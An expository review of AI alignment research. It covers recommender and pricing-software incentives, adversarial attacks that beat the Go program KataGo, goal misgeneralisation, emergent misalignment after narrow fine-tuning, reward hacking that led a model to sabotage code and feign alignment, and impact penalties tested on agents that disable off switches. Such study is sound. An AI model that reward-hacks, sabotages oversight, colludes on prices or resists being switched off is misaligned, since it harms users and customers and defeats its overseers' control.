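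The researchers found that a change in training can remove this protection. They used population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst ones with copies of the best. In one test, a program could give up half a point in the current round to gain a full point in the next. Each copy was trained to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should not have made this trade. Copies trained the ordinary way didn't, but population-based training often produced copies that did. Copies that happened to make the trade scored better later, so the selection process kept them.

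Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose choices affected readers' interests and whether they came back. With population-based training, the recommender made more accurate predictions but also changed its readers faster and further. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above about 60%, so only the more accurate systems exploited the incentive.

This finding weakens Drexler's claim that a short-term goal gives a system no reason to influence the future. Each copy in these experiments had such a goal, but developers selected copies by their results over a longer period and so ended up with a system that shaped the future. Companies may be doing something similar when they repeatedly test versions of a recommender and keep the one with the best monthly figures.

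The evidence comes from toy simulations, and the researchers built the news simulation so that recommendations would change readers. It doesn't show that any real platform has learned to do this. As a remedy, they tried moving each copy between separate groups of users so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

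Pricing software has an even smaller action space than a recommender, since it only outputs a price. Its objective is usually the seller's profit, which doesn't include what customers lose by paying more.

Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which the sellers were programs using Q-learning, a simple method that estimates from experience how much each action will pay over time. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs learned to charge more than they would under normal competition. Nobody told them to collude, and they couldn't send each other messages.

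A calculation shows why high prices can be stable. Suppose two petrol stations each make €1,000 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it makes €1,800 that day, but its rival then cuts its price too, and both make €400 a day from then on. Let γ again be the weight on each step relative to the one before, with one step per day.

| γ | Value of keeping the price high | Value of undercutting |
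|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1,000 | €1,800 |
| 0.5 | €2,000 | €2,200 |
| 0.9 | €10,000 | €5,400 |

Keeping the price high pays off once γ reaches about 0.57. The programs only have to learn that low prices today lead to low profits later, and they need no concept of a cartel or a customer to do so.

There is also evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Researchers have also found patterns of automatic repricing on Amazon that are consistent with unspoken collusion. These data can't show exactly what the software learned, but the German result is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, since that should also have helped a firm that was the only one in its market to adopt the software.

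Language models can produce similar outcomes. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in simulated markets with two or three sellers and found prices above the competitive level even with three. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating.

Such arrangements may be fragile in practice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that high prices become harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience. In the petrol example, a station with γ = 0.5 would undercut a more patient rival. Theory and laboratory experiments with people also suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, and most of the algorithmic studies cover only two sellers. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, whether prices end up competitive can also depend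 on whether the software is designed to learn what it would have earned at other prices.

### Whether the fault lies with businesses

One objection is that the systems did what their owners wanted. On this view, sellers want profit and platforms want attention, so the remedy is better regulation or better business aims, and AI alignment would not help.

This is largely right about prices. The software is task-aligned from the seller's point of view, and regulators could protect customers without building concern for their welfare, or any other human value, into it. They could limit how often sellers change prices, forbid software that sets prices based on rivals' past prices, or penalise margins that stay unusually high. *Institutional AI* also proposes such a measure, public rules for markets run by language models.

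But the reply leaves out the software's apparent effect on competition in Germany. Petrol stations wanted higher profits before they bought it, but competition held them back. When both firms in a market used software, competition seems to have restrained them less. An objective that omits customers can be harmless until sellers get good at pursuing it. Competition law mostly targets agreements, and there may be none here. So regulators can't treat the software as just another way to pursue an old aim.

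For recommenders, the reply assumes that commercial success requires harming users or society. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* states that platforms optimise for engagement because it is best for business. In the experiment it describes, other rankings made people's beliefs more accurate and, in some cases, increased agreement between liberals and conservatives.

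Stray and colleagues tested the commercial side, with mixed results. The new rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. At least on X, the existing ranking apparently wasn't the best available even for keeping people on the site. Businesses care about more than time, but the conflict between business and society seems weaker than the reply suggests.

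The incentive that Krueger and colleagues describe fits the reply worst. A news site that measures click predictions doesn't want to lose half of its less predictable readers. If its recommender drives them away to make its predictions more accurate, it fails the business as well as the readers. This is a failure of task alignment, and the site's owners could fix it by measuring how many readers stay, without any theory of human values.

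Values are needed most where a feed affects things that are hard to measure and that people disagree about, such as political hostility. A regulator can compare a petrol price with costs, but deciding how much worse a user's experience may become in return for less polarisation requires a judgement about what matters. Someone has to make that judgement, whether it is built into the recommender or into a separate program that changes its results.

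### What evidence would settle the point

The most useful experiment on recommenders would vary how strongly a platform optimises for engagement. For a year or more, one group of users could see a random selection of posts from the accounts they follow, another a weak engagement ranking, and others progressively stronger ones. Researchers would measure wellbeing, political hostility and satisfaction in each group. If the model is right, some of these should improve at first and then get worse as the ranking gets stronger. If they level off instead, the platform's objective is incomplete but the losses are limited, and a few corrections may be enough. The experiment would have to include phone use and give everyone in a community the same ranking, so that it also captured changes in what people post.

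A platform could test for an incentive to change users by giving one group a recommender trained on immediate clicks and another group a recommender selected by its results over several months. It would then move both groups to the same neutral feed. If the second group had become more predictable and its interests had drifted further, Krueger and colleagues' concern about this incentive would apply outside simulations. Similar drift in both groups would be evidence against that.

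Regulators could stagger the release of pricing software across local markets and require some of the programs to maximise only the current day's profit. If those programs kept prices competitive, limiting the objective's time span would protect customers, as Drexler's approach predicts. If prices still rose, perhaps because companies kept whichever version earned the most over a year, regulators would have to control how companies select the software as well as what they tell it to maximise.

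## Does training on one task change behaviour elsewhere?

A system may not pursue what its developers trained it to maximise, although the proposed tests of recommenders and pricing software assume that it does. Training rewards a system only for what it does in the situations that come up during training. Different habits can earn the same reward in those situations but lead to different behaviour in new ones.

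Training a general model on one task can change how it behaves on others. A system can also learn something other than its intended task, and people may not notice until circumstances change. A chess engine can have only the second problem because it has no other tasks, but a general model specialised for one domain can have both.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could make only legal moves, and it could consult KataGo's neural network about any position but could not see the network's weights.

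The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go put the attacker ahead. This looks like a technicality, and the researchers easily blocked it with a rule about when KataGo could pass. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

So they trained another attacker against the patched program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also worked without the patch. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the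 attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Even amateurs beat the attacker at Go. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, on the project's website, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

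KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original attack soon stopped working. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues found that newly trained attackers could beat this defence and two others (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). In the second defence, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

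| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the nine-round version, won 81% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

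Defending against any one known attack is easy. But rings come in a huge number of variants, and training KataGo on some of them didn't enable it to handle the rest. A person who understands one ring can easily deal with the others. Rings are also rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little training on them.

KataGo was trained to win at Go, and a version also trained to promote human welfare would misjudge the same rings of stones. The attacks are therefore no argument for value alignment, but they show that a system can beat every human on average and still be unreliable at its own task. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences, though they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

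The attacked versions of KataGo are out of date. In July 2026 KataGo released its first official version that supports transformer networks. These networks are stronger than all its earlier ones, and by mid-September KataGo was training with them. The vision transformer in the 2024 experiments had the same weakness, so switching to transformers is no reason to assume that the weakness is gone. Nobody seems to have published a test of ring attacks on the new networks.

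### Running past the coin

KataGo's skill failed in unfamiliar positions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that kept their skill in unfamiliar situations but used it for the wrong purpose. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

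In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, since nothing in the training established whether colour or shape mattered.

A third game is closer to Omohundro's concern about resources. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Gathering resources therefore doesn't always require a plan, since this agent had learned to collect something that used to help, whereas Omohundro's robot gathers resources because it calculates that they will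 help.

Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can do more damage than an incompetent one. They expect goal misgeneralisation when training is varied enough to produce robust skills and some simpler goal matches the intended one throughout training, and both conditions are common.

The right kind of variety in training helps a great deal. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, even though always running right would still have got the coin in at least 98% of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that kept learning in the changed levels and came to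 go for the coin without any new information about rewards.

So the coin problem is largely solved, but the people who solved it knew they had to vary the coin's position. Developers of a medical system can't list everything that happens to go together in their data. If most of the scans that show a certain disease came from one hospital's machine, the system might learn to recognise the machine. The remedy is still to use better data and test on unfamiliar cases, which doesn't require the system to have human values.

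### Training on insecure code

Narrow training can have a stranger result in language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained insecure code and didn't mention the security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected.

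The model's behaviour also changed outside programming. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines that might make them feel woozy, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. Another language model judged 20% of its answers to eight selected questions to be misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

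Three control groups help to narrow down the cause:

- Some models received very similar training, but on secure code.
- Some learned to comply with harmful requests, the usual result of removing a model's safeguards.
- Some learned from the same insecure code, but with users who had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

None of them became misaligned in a similar way. The last group is the most informative because its code was identical, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the flaws matters. A model that hides a flaw in a customer's program is acting like someone who wants to do harm, whereas one that writes the same flaw for a teacher is being helpful.

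The effect was stronger in more capable models. It was nearly absent in weaker ones and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. This makes it less likely that the effect will disappear as models improve, although all these models are now old.

Developers give a language model its helpful manner by training it further after it has learned to predict text. One popular theory was that emergent misalignment depends on this later training. To test this, the researchers trained a base model, which had only learned to predict text, on the same insecure code. The model answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a small web application for it to complete. It often gave misaligned answers, more often than a version that had received the later training. The exact rates are uncertain, because a program that displays "join my cult" could count as either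 insecure code or a misaligned answer, but the theory can't be the whole explanation.

Stopping training early wouldn't reliably prevent misalignment. In a smaller model, misalignment began to grow after about 40 training steps, while the model was still getting better at writing insecure code, so there was no point at which it had learned the task without also becoming misaligned.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

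Training on insecure code turned out to be a relatively weak cause of misalignment on unrelated questions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, such as telling a kayaker that a helmet isn't strictly necessary. Up to 40% of these models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for the best open model trained on insecure code, and 99% were coherent, up from 67%. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

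The same group then asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't limit its bad advice to medicine. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn to give harmful advice only on medical questions, but that learning to give it in general is more stable and more efficient. An intuitive reason is that "give harmful advice" is a simpler rule than "give harmful advice if the question is medical, and otherwise behave as before".

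To get the narrow result, they had to penalise the model for changing its behaviour on other subjects, as *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* explains. In outline, training then minimised

error on the medical examples + λ × change in behaviour on other subjects

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the model can change as much as it likes elsewhere. With a suitable penalty, it gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

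Drexler expected skills far from a system's task to be absent. A specialised language model still has them, and the easiest way to learn the new task may change how it uses them. But the same finding supports Drexler's advice to count side effects, since the penalty worked by discouraging changes elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about what changes inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring patterns in a model's internal activity and, as Betley and colleagues recount, found one associated with a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active on unrelated questions. On this account, the model has learned to play a malicious character.

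Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this is too simple, because the harm doesn't spread evenly. They recorded the original model's internal activity for each test question and compared it with the average for the training examples. If θ is the angle between the two patterns, the distance between them is

d = 1 − cos θ

Two patterns that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. The researchers then trained the model on the harmful examples and scored its answers. Questions closer to the training examples got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean one ranking exactly reversed the other. Before the harmful training, the average correlation was −0.07.

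Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Harm fell with distance in some and rose in others. If harmful training simply activated a general evil persona, the two groups should have behaved more alike.

Another experiment is evidence against a single cause of misalignment. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with misaligned answers, and remove it. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. A fix developed for one specialised model could therefore make another more misaligned.

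### Predicting which subjects change

If distance predicts the harm, a developer could check which subjects are at risk before training a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before harmful training helps to predict how it will answer particular questions afterwards. According to their slides, these predictions accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation in scores, which is accurate enough to help a developer decide where to test first but not to replace testing.

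Small changes in wording limit these predictions. Li and colleagues added a few random characters or word fragments to the end of a question. This barely changed the question's meaning but could greatly change how harmful the answer was. Distance didn't predict these changes. A more detailed measure predicted them better, but only moderately well.

Deliberately removing a safeguard in one area may also change a model's behaviour in others. A company that wants a security specialist might train a general model to stop refusing questions about hacking. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, trained two small models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety, then measured refusals in seven areas. The models could become more willing to answer harmful requests in areas the researchers hadn't targeted.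 Removing refusals about safety had the larger effect, for example on requests involving bias.

Areas that the model represented in similar ways were more likely to change together. Adding a small amount of training data from the affected areas largely restored the refusals there, while the model still answered more of the targeted requests. So the company could probably train a model to specialise in security, as long as it checked the other areas and repaired any that were affected.

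### Cheating in realistic training

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately taught a model to do something harmful. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, describes an experiment closer to ordinary practice. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring during training, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

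The researchers gave a language model information about such tricks and then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its models. As they expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than it was. As a programming agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work, including the code for the study itself.

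Ordinary safety training only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in conversations like those in its safety training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A hospital that tested a specialised model only by chatting with it could miss the same problem.

Three measures worked better: preventing the model from cheating, making its safety training more varied, and telling it during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable. With the third, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to broader misalignment. This fits the result from Betley and colleagues' control group, in which users had asked for insecure code. In both cases, permission changed what the model learned from producing the same kind of output.

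The experiment was partly artificial, since the researchers told the model about the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks could work. But it is the most relevant evidence for developers who want a superhuman specialist. These developers can't rely only on copying human experts, so they are likely to reward results, and a very capable model may find flaws in the scoring that they missed.

### How broad the spread is

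One critic of this research accepts that the models changed but doubts that the change is strong or broad. The 20% figure for GPT-4o came from selected questions. The critic pointed out that on questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 5.7%, close to the 5.2% for a model that had merely lost its safeguards. Some of the higher rates also came from asking the model to format its answers as code, which made the test more like the training.

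The critic objected similarly to the later experiments. Training on bad medical advice has a stronger effect than training on insecure code, but people are asking for advice in both the training data and the test questions. On this view, misalignment spreads weakly from code to conversation and strongly only from one kind of advice to another.

Soligo replied that the disagreement was largely about the meaning of "broad". Her group defined domains by subject, so going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme or a murder is a large change in domain, even if both are advice. She also pointed to OpenAI's finding that training on examples of reward hacking made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

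Later evidence supports part of the critic's case. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%, so the form of the training examples matters a great deal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile than earlier work had implied. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for length, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again.

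Still, Soligo's definition is more useful for a hospital. A patient who uses a medical model may well ask it about money or marriage too, and the resemblance between these questions and medical ones would not reassure them. The critic's objection matters more for a model that only reads scans or writes code, because its training looks much less like a conversation.

Betley and colleagues acknowledge that harmful answers to their test questions may not predict how much damage a model would do in practice. The Anthropic study is stronger on this point because it included attempts at sabotage.

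### From bad advice to superhuman skill

The main limit of this evidence is that none of these models was superhuman at the task it was trained on, and most learned to do that task badly. Developers of a superhuman diagnostic system will train it on correct diagnoses, and that training may not cause harmful behaviour in other tasks. The models that learned to write secure code did not become misaligned in the same way.

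A few mistakes in the training data probably wouldn't have much effect on a model's behaviour elsewhere. When Betley and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. The threshold may differ for other models and tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that harmless specialised training could weaken a model's safety elsewhere if it teaches habits that don't suit other subjects, but they haven't established this.

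Purpose-built systems are not at risk of emergent misalignment because they have no other behaviour to corrupt. If Stockfish's developers trained it on bad evaluations, it would only play worse chess. The KataGo attacks are a much better guide to what can go wrong with such systems.

### An experiment on a medical model

To find out whether superhuman specialisation changes a general model's behaviour elsewhere, researchers would have to train one that really is superhuman. They could start with several copies of the same general model and give each the same amount of further training:

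| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| Sound scoring | difficult diagnoses, with carefully checked scoring |
| Flawed scoring | the same cases, but with full marks for an answer that lists every plausible disease |
| Permitted cheating | the same flawed scoring, with instructions that exploiting it is acceptable |
| General training | a mixture of ordinary tasks |

The researchers would continue until the copy with sound scoring beat the best specialists on new cases. They would test every copy outside medicine at regular intervals. They would fix the questions in advance, to answer the critic's objection, and include some that closely resemble medical cases and others that don't. They would also have each copy work as an agent, for instance by managing a clinic's files, because conversations alone could miss the problem. Finally, they would train attackers to look for each copy's worst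 behaviour, because average results can hide a weakness, as they did with KataGo.

If the copy with sound scoring became superhuman and still behaved like the copy with general training, specialisation itself would be safe in this respect, and task alignment would be enough. If only the copy with flawed scoring changed, developers would need to fix the flaws in their scoring, or perhaps just tell the model it may exploit them, but they still wouldn't need to build human values into the medical objective. If the copy with sound scoring also became more harmful outside medicine as its diagnoses improved, developers would have to protect the model's values whenever they improved its medical skill.

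## Can limits on a system's effects replace human values?

Developers who can't write human values into an objective could limit the system instead. They could restrict how much it changes the world, how hard it searches for the best result, how far ahead it plans or what it knows. Drexler wanted the score for a task to count the side effects that matter to people, which requires someone to list them. Other researchers have looked for limits that work without such a list.

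### Penalising any large change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose penalising a system for changing the world much at all. They give it the utility function

U = u − μR

where u scores the assigned task, R measures the system's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against success. They cap u, so that no success is big enough to justify an enormous impact, and leave R without a cap.

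To work out R, the system compares the world it expects if it is on with the world it would expect if nobody had ever managed to switch it on. Any action moves some atoms, so the comparison has to ignore trivial differences. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a long list of readings, possibly billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of readings, X means that the system is on and ¬X means that it isn't, one version of the penalty is

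R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

This is the largest difference that the system makes to the probability of any set of readings.

Suppose the list's only reading is whether the Shanghai exchange closes higher on a certain day, and the probability of a rise is 52% without the system. Sound investment advice would raise it to 53% and score 8 on the task, while rigging the market would raise it to 95% and score 10. With μ = 100, the advice is worth 8 − 100 × 0.01 = 7, and the rigging is worth 10 − 100 × 0.43 = −33.

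The list is meant to be so long and varied that a system couldn't gain great power without disturbing something on it, so it can include things nobody values, such as the rotation of Io. The penalty also stays small when a system has a large effect that it couldn't have predicted. If a household robot serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this changes the result of a close election, R stays small because the robot couldn't have predicted that outcome.

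Getting useful work out of such a system is harder. Developers could start with a very large μ, at which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is safe, because the system might do nothing through a million small reductions, and the next one might skip the useful range and make the system dangerous. There may be no useful range, because even the news that an AI system had done something could influence economic policy or later AI research.

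"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests exempting the system's answer from the impact penalty. This removes the system's incentive to affect the world in any other way, but it doesn't make the answer safe. The paper also describes two systems that help aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate assuming the other system is off, in which case the laser would miss and its own impact would be low. The method is ingenious but fails if the systems can observe each other. The paper includes no experiments.

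### Preserving the ability to do other things

Alexander Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorem, helped to develop a penalty that researchers could test. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that damage usually gets in the way of many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. They therefore give an agent some extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. They call the method attainable utility preservation:

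R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- s is the current state, a is an action, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for extra goal i, over time, if it took action a now. The sums run over all the extra goals.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot has two extra goals. If it does nothing, it could later score 10 on one and 6 on the other. Breaking a machine would reduce these scores to 4 and 5. The total change is 7 and the scale is 16, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29. Walking around the machine might change the scores to 9.8 and 5.9, giving a penalty of about 0.01.

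Surprisingly, the extra goals can be meaningless. Turner and his co-authors generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent expects people to switch it off, disabling the switch makes it far more able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain. Counting gains therefore discourages the behaviour Omohundro predicted.

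The researchers tested several versions in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could earn its reward in a way that had a bad side effect:

- *Crate:* it could push a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out.
- *Person:* it could bump into someone pacing up and down.
- *Switch:* it could disable its off switch.
- *Vase:* it could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and put the vase back to be destroyed.
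- *Pallet:* it could block a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Crate | Person | Switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full method, planning ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Full method, no planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Comparison with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
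| Comparison with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The last two rows differ from the full method in their baseline, the situation the agent compares its results with. An agent that compares the world with its starting state treats the pallet's ordinary movement as a change to prevent. An agent that compares it with a world where it never acted has a reason to destroy the vase after saving it, because the vase was destroyed in that world. The full method avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

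The version that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, but no system has such a model outside a toy problem. Without planning, the agent disabled its off switch because the harm came too late to be counted in the penalty. If it did nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so the penalty for acting now was 1 when it should have been 250.

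### A harder test

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests and described avoiding side effects as a large, unsolved problem. SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, and the researchers measure side effects by how much the agent disturbs those green patterns.

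Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used only one extra goal, which a small neural network had derived from random exploration. They compared their agents with others that had the same kind of training but no penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | slightly higher | 28% |
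| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. A simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting position, prevented more damage in two of the tasks. But when cells appeared at random, agents with that penalty usually wandered and earned nothing.

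Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about tuning also proved relevant. When the researchers made the penalty several times stronger, the agent became more cautious, and beyond a certain point it stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this by adjusting λ while the system runs, with a mathematical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a guarantee is much more useful for damage that people can tolerate more than once, such as broken crates, than for a disaster that must not happen even once.

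### Searching less hard

A penalised system still searches for the highest score it can get, and a strong enough search may find whatever the penalty misses. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed weakening the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantilizer, which she presented at a conference in 2016.

A quantilizer needs a trusted source of ordinary actions, such as a record of what human professionals do. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 1, it imitates the professionals. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the top-ranked action.

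Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this can add. Let D(a) be the probability that a professional would take action a. The quantilizer keeps actions whose probabilities add up to q, then multiplies each by 1/q so that they add up to 1. It therefore takes no action more than 1/q times as often as a professional would:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

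Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the ordinary cost. If the ordinary cost is 0.001 and q = 0.05, the limit is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02.

Suppose a professional is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which causes a disaster, counted as 1 unit of harm. The professional picks that plan one time in 1,000. The quantilizer picks at random from the 50 highest-scoring plans, so if the disastrous plan is among them, it picks that plan one time in 50, which gives the figure of 0.02. A maximiser would pick the disastrous plan every time if that plan had the highest score.

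The designers only have to trust that professionals rarely cause the disaster; they don't have to know what it is. In MIRI's example, a system told to reduce cancer could do so by making people die of something else first. If doctors almost never do anything like that, a quantilizer based on doctors' behavior will rarely do it either.

That trust can be misplaced. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, the faulty objective ranks the crash highest. If a quantilizer starts from a random choice among the four switch settings and keeps the half the objective ranks highest, it crashes the trains half the time. Starting from the choices of competent signallers would nearly eliminate crashes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such trusted distributions would come from, and *when to use quantilization* states that the method assumes people don't often make the mistakes they left out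 of the objective. A quantilizer trained on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers would violate this assumption.

The protection also weakens over repeated decisions, as Taylor recognised. A 2% risk of disaster may be tolerable once, but over 100 independent decisions with that risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 87%.

Superhuman systems face a more basic difficulty. Suppose a research plan has 40 steps, and an expert would choose the best option at each step half the time. The chance of an expert choosing the best option at all 40 is about one in a trillion. A quantilizer that ranked whole plans would need a q about that small to follow the best plan reliably, and the bound would then allow a trillion times the expected harm of an expert's plan. A quantilizer can be a safer way to do what very good professionals do on a good day, but it offers less protection as its performance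 moves far beyond theirs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly expects that making agents optimise less would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

### Planning one step at a time

The same report presents limiting how far ahead training makes a system plan as a more promising approach. A chess robot whose goal covers only the current game has little reason to stop people from unplugging it, but many useful tasks take longer than one game. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep the safety of a short planning horizon while still letting systems do long tasks.

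Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its reward now plus all its expected later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains it to maximise

r_now + r_approval

for each step separately. Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance. It earns nothing in training for setting up a trick that pays off later.

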